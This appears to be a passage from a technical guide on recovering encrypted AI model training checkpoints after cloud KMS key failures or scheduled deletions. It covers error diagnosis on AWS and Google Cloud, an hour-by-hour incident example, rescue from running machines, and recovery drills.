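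Each copy appears to be complete, so Google's arrangement is closer to the table's row for two full copies than to a quorum. Google relies on guarded buildings and a short list of people to keep the chance of theft for each copy well below the 1% in the table. One working safe is enough to restart the system, without gathering custodians. A smaller developer without guarded sites on several continents would get a better balance from a 3-of-5 quorum, with the shares held in bank vaults or by otherwise unconnected law firms.

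## Recovering a checkpoint after its key fails, and rehearsing it

When a checkpoint will not decrypt, an operator should identify the cause before changing anything, because the right response depends on it. Waiting works in an outage, but if the key is scheduled for deletion, waiting uses up the time left to cancel it. If the key is already gone, rebooting a machine, which fixes many other faults, can erase the last copy of the data key from memory.

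### Telling the causes apart

The error usually narrows down the cause. AWS's *Decrypt* separates server errors (status code 500), which are worth retrying, from rejected requests (400), which will normally keep failing until somebody changes the key, the permissions or the request. Some of the Google Cloud wording below comes from *Troubleshoot CMEK issues*, a guide for users of its event-routing service, so other services may phrase it differently.

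| Cause | AWS | Google Cloud | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service failing | Timeout, `KMSInternalException` or `KeyUnavailableException` | Timeout or server error | Keep the run going and retry with growing waits |
| Permission refused | `AccessDeniedException` | "Permission ... denied on resource" | Find out who removed the permission, then restore it |
| Key disabled | `DisabledException` | "not enabled, current state is: DISABLED" | Find out why, then enable it |
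| Key awaiting deletion | `DisabledException` or `KMSInvalidStateException`, with "pending deletion" in the message | Key version state `DESTROY_SCHEDULED` | Cancel the deletion |
| Key gone | `NotFoundException` | Key version state `DESTROYED` | Protect the running machines, then look for other copies of the key |

A missing permission and a missing key can produce the same error message. Amazon S3 returns one error whether the key does not exist, is in another region or is one the caller may not use. Google's permission error ends with "or it may not exist". An engineer working from the training account may therefore be unable to tell a permission problem that takes five minutes to fix from a permanent loss, so somebody with access to the key account has to check whether the key still exists.

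The codes are less reliable for keys held outside the standard service. On AWS, `KMSInvalidStateException` can have many causes for such keys. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting external key stores*, the error for a timeout also depends on how reliable the connection to the external store has been over a five-minute period. If an external key manager refuses Google permission to use a key, Google Cloud disables its own version of that key, so the operator sees a disabled key even though nobody chose to disable it. Google's remedy is to fix the permission and rotate the key, but recovering older checkpoints would presumably also require re-enabling the disabled version.

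A team can work through the diagnosis in this order:

1. Stop any automation that reboots or replaces machines. This costs little, and matters a great deal if the key turns out to be gone.
2. Decrypt a small test file under a different key in the same region. If that times out too, treat the problem as an outage.
3. If the test works, have somebody in the key account look up the failing key's state. AWS answers this request in every key state. If AWS cannot find the key, the audit log should contain the kind of entry shown in AWS's *DeleteKey*, which records the actual deletion.
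4. Try one recent checkpoint and one old one. If only some fail, suspect a single key version.
5. If the key is enabled and the permissions are right, check the labels bound to the encryption. AWS reports a wrong label as `InvalidCiphertextException`, the same error it gives for a corrupt data key.

Twilio's *Reverse ETL Sync Fails with Cloud KMS Error cryptoKeyVersion is not enabled* describes a partial failure like the one in step 4. Some of a customer's data-sync jobs failed while others succeeded, because each job's saved state needed the key version in use when the job began. The case did not involve AI checkpoints, but a long training run could fail in the same way if its key has been rotated.

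### Cancelling a deletion

If the key is awaiting deletion, the recovery has six steps:

1. Remove the access of whoever scheduled the deletion. Revoke the credentials, end open sessions, and stop the script if a faulty tool was responsible.
2. Look up the exact deletion time and cancel the deletion. If the window is about to end, do this first.
3. Leave the key disabled while checking its policy and its grants, which are permissions that AWS attaches to a key separately from the policy.
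4. Enable the key.
5. Decrypt a recent checkpoint and an old one, using the identity that normally performs restores.
6. Create a clean key, direct new saves to it, and re-wrap the existing checkpoints.

Removing access comes first because an intruder can still do harm while the key is awaiting deletion. AWS rejects a second deletion request for such a key, so nobody can shorten the waiting period directly. But somebody with permission to cancel the deletion could replace a 30-day wait with a 7-day one, so a cancellation that nobody on the team made is also a warning. The intruder could also delete any imported key material during the wait.

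AWS and Google Cloud both leave a key disabled after its scheduled deletion is cancelled. This is a good time to check the key's policy, because the key is no longer due to be destroyed and a thief cannot use it. If a run has already stopped, a 15-minute check costs about $31,000 on the example cluster, which is a reasonable price to avoid giving an intruder access to the key again.

Re-wrapping has to wait until the old key is enabled. If a faulty script scheduled the deletion and nobody misused the key, the team can skip re-wrapping. If the team suspects misuse, Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* advises re-encrypting the data and then disabling the old key version or scheduling its destruction.

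Disks need separate treatment. Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys* describes a way to move a disk to a new key without downtime, though not on every machine type. AWS's *How do I encrypt an existing unencrypted Amazon EBS volume* explains that AWS can't change an existing disk's key, so the team must create a new disk from a snapshot.

#### Who needs the rights

According to AWS's *cancel_key_deletion*, only an identity in the account that owns a key can cancel its deletion, so even a full administrator of the training account needs a role in the key account to do it. At least two people should be able to take on an emergency role in the key account that can view keys, cancel deletions and enable keys, but not schedule deletions.

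A separate security administrator should keep the right to change key policies, but the decryption test should run from the training account. A test run by a key administrator could succeed even if the training job lacked permission to decrypt. AWS allows decryption across accounts, so the test can run from the training account even if the key is in a different one.

On Google Cloud, cancelling a key version's scheduled destruction requires the `cloudkms.cryptoKeyVersions.restore` permission. The Cloud KMS Admin role includes both this permission and the one to destroy key versions, so a team that wants to separate the two needs a custom role.

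### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose that at 18:00 on a Friday, an intruder using an automation role's stolen credentials schedules the example cluster's AWS key for deletion, with the minimum 7-day waiting period. The cluster costs $125,000 an hour and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, most recently at 17:50. It keeps no checkpoint copies in CPU memory. The times are invented.

| Time | Event | Hours left |
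|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The intruder schedules the deletion | 168 |
| 18:15 | The alarm reaches the on-call engineer | 167.8 |
| 18:20 | A save fails, but training continues | 167.7 |
| 18:40 | The key's owner confirms that nobody planned the deletion | 167.3 |
| 18:55 | The engineer revokes the stolen credentials | 167.1 |
| 19:10 | A machine fails and the run stops | 166.8 |
| 19:30 | A colleague with the emergency role cancels the deletion | 166.5 |
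| 19:45 | After a check of the policy and grants, the colleague enables the key | Window cancelled |
| 19:50 | The restore identity decrypts a checkpoint | |
| 20:25 | Training resumes from the 17:50 checkpoint | |

The team used 90 minutes of the 168 hours, but the run still lost 2 hours and 35 minutes. It repeated 80 minutes of work and stood idle for 75, at a total cost of about $323,000. With a working key, the run would have lost only 55 minutes to the same machine failure, so the deletion request caused the other 1 hour and 40 minutes, or about $208,000. Recent copies in memory and a standby machine would have avoided most of that.

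If the key had protected only an archive, an engineer who first read the alarm at 09:00 on Monday would still have had 105 hours to cancel its deletion.

If a key version encrypts a file with a locked retention period, Google Cloud does not let anyone destroy that version until the period ends, which can give a team more time. This applies only to files that Google's storage service encrypted, since the service would have no record of which key a developer's own software had used.

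### Rescuing data from running machines

Once a key is destroyed, the running machines may hold the only usable copies of the model. An attached disk stays readable because the server already has the disk's data key, and the GPUs hold the current weights unencrypted. Nobody should detach a disk, reboot a machine or restart the job until the team has saved what it can. The team also has to suspend scheduled updates, job time limits and automatic repair, any of which could restart a machine.

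Google Cloud machines can be set to shut down within seven hours, and possibly much sooner, after somebody disables or destroys a disk's key. Google Cloud says this setting is off by default, but the team should check it immediately because it determines how much time the rescue has.

#### Saving the state in memory

The job should first save a complete checkpoint under a new wrapping key, without restarting, because GPU memory holds the newest state and a crash would erase it. This is easy if the checkpoint software refers to its key by an alias, a name that an administrator can point at a different key. AWS allows that change even while the old key is awaiting deletion. When AWS deletes the key, it also deletes the alias, and the administrator then has to create it again. If the software reads a fixed key name only at start-up, changing the name may require a restart, which the team must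 avoid.

Machines keep failing during the switch to a spare key, so it makes sense to create that key in advance and test the switch. At one failure every two hours, the chance of losing a machine before the save is about 4% if the switch takes five minutes and 39% if it takes an hour. A single failure leaves the checkpoint incomplete unless another machine holds a copy of the failed machine's share.

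A key agent may also have cached the data key of a recent checkpoint that the developer's own software encrypted. Encrypting that one key under the new wrapping key makes every copy of the checkpoint readable again, without moving any data. The agent must not let the cached key expire before this is done.

#### Copying the disks

The team should then copy files from each mounted disk to storage that uses the new key. The copy has to run on the machine itself, which can read the decrypted files. At an assumed 1 GB per second, Lablup's 1.3 TB checkpoint would take about 22 minutes to copy.

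A disk snapshot is not a substitute, because on AWS it would depend on the destroyed key, and Google Cloud does not allow snapshots of a disk whose key is disabled or destroyed. Google's method for moving a disk to a new key probably also fails once the old key is unavailable, because it re-encrypts the existing data key. Before releasing any machine, the team should load the rescued checkpoint on a different one.

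### If no machine holds a copy

The next places to look are replicas and backups of the key. If the developer's own software encrypted the files, the fastest route is a surviving multi-Region key or a second independent wrapping key, since the team needs only a copy of the files and permission to use the key. An HSM backup takes longer because somebody has to restore a cluster from it, and on AWS it helps only software that calls the HSM directly. Offline escrow comes last because it is the slowest.

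Nobody should delete the encrypted files while this search continues. They cost little to keep, and a key recovered from a forgotten replica or escrow file would be useless without them.

If every copy of the key is gone, the team has to go back to an older checkpoint protected by a different key. For a cluster the size of Lablup's, at $5 per GPU-hour, returning to a week-old checkpoint means repeating about $423,000 of training. Repeating the whole 55-day run would cost about $3.3 million.

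If a model has been released, the servers that run it may still hold the weights, in which case the developer can keep offering the model or fine-tune it. Resuming training from those weights would require rebuilding the optimizer state, and training might be unstable at first.

### Why a successful backup proves little

A backup job that copies files encrypted before upload can succeed every night without using their keys. A matching checksum shows that an encrypted file's bytes have not changed, but it would match even if the key were gone. Listing the files doesn't show that the key exists either, because Google Cloud still lets users list and delete files whose key is gone.

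Google's storage service encrypts each file's checksums, as well as its data, under the customer's key, so retrieving a checksum probably tests whether the key works. AWS offers a "dry run" that checks whether a decryption request would succeed without returning any data. One option makes the dry run check only permissions, without any encrypted data key, so passing it doesn't show that a particular checkpoint can be opened. Both checks need few enough resources to run daily, but only a restore tests the whole recovery process.

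A message that a restore has started is also weak evidence that it worked. In the forum question *Replacing unecrypted EBS volumes with encrypted ones on the running EC2 instances*, a customer reports getting a success message for an AWS disk that did not exist. A reply suggests missing key permissions as the cause. AWS's *Why does the new Amazon EBS volume I created from an encrypted snapshot not exist?* confirms that a disk restored from a snapshot can fail to appear if its key is disabled, deleted or in another region.

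### Four drills

Each drill should measure the time to the first successful decryption and the amount of work lost. The clock starts when the fault begins, not when somebody notices it, because the drill also tests how quickly the fault is detected. Work lost is the training the run has to repeat plus the time it stands idle. In the Friday incident, the first successful decryption came 1 hour and 50 minutes after the fault began, and the run lost 2 hours and 35 minutes.

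The pass marks below are suggestions for the example cluster, assuming that it has in-memory copies, standby machines and a 3-of-5 escrow.

| Drill | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Block the key service for 2 hours and 22 minutes during a run, and stop one machine | Training resumes within 15 minutes, the run loses under 30 minutes, and no unencrypted checkpoint reaches a disk |
| Restore an archived checkpoint in another region, using only that region's keys | First decryption within 1 hour, and the model reproduces its recorded test results within 8 hours |
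| Recover from escrow with one custodian absent | First decryption within 48 hours, and no other data key leaves the offline computer |
| Cancel a deletion with the main administrator account unavailable | First decryption within 4 hours, by somebody who cannot schedule deletions |

#### Blocking the key service

The team should block network traffic instead of disabling the key, because a disabled key produces refusals and the software may handle those differently from timeouts. A firewall rule on the training machines does not stop S3 from calling the key service on their behalf, so the drill also has to block access to the checkpoint bucket. The team should start with a small test run. It should keep measuring after the block ends, because retries may then overload the service.

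#### Restoring in another region

The restore should use an identity with no rights over keys in the home region. Otherwise, it could decrypt a file with a home-region key, and the drill would pass without showing that recovery works when those keys are unavailable. On AWS, each decryption request should also name the expected key. If a request doesn't name one, AWS determines which key to use from the encrypted data key.

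Someone other than the archive's owner should choose the checkpoint for a rehearsal at random, with old checkpoints included. Checking the restored model requires test results from the time of the original save, so the checkpoint software should record the model's output on a small fixed set of inputs when it saves each checkpoint.

#### Recovering from escrow without exposing live weights

This drill should use the real custodians and the real private key, but a worthless checkpoint. The team fills a file with random numbers, encrypts it with the normal checkpoint software, and escrows its data key under the usual public key. The custodians decrypt only that data key on the offline computer and release it. If the data key leaks, an attacker can decrypt only the random numbers. The organizer should pick the absent custodian at random and tell nobody in advance, or the others may prepare for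 the absence.

Recovering the dummy file does not prove that the live checkpoints can be recovered, because somebody could have replaced the public key when the software saved them. To make them testable, the software can use a one-way function to compute a check value from each checkpoint's data key, and store the value with the checkpoint. The custodians then decrypt a live checkpoint's data key offline, recompute the check value and report only whether it matches. Neither the data key nor the weights leave the offline computer.

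The private key is the more valuable target during the drill. The custodians must combine their shares to use it, so two people should watch the offline computer throughout, and the computer should keep nothing afterward.

#### Cancelling without the main administrator

For practice, the team should schedule the deletion of a temporary key, never a live one. The temporary key should be in the same account as the live key, with the same policy and one test file, so that the drill exercises the same permissions. Somebody schedules the deletion without warning the on-call staff, so the drill also tests the alarm. The organizer then declares that the usual administrator account and the login system it depends on are unavailable.

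If an organization-wide rule forbids scheduling key deletions, the first attempt should fail and trigger the alarm for blocked requests. The organizer can then exempt only the temporary key and remove the exemption when the drill ends.
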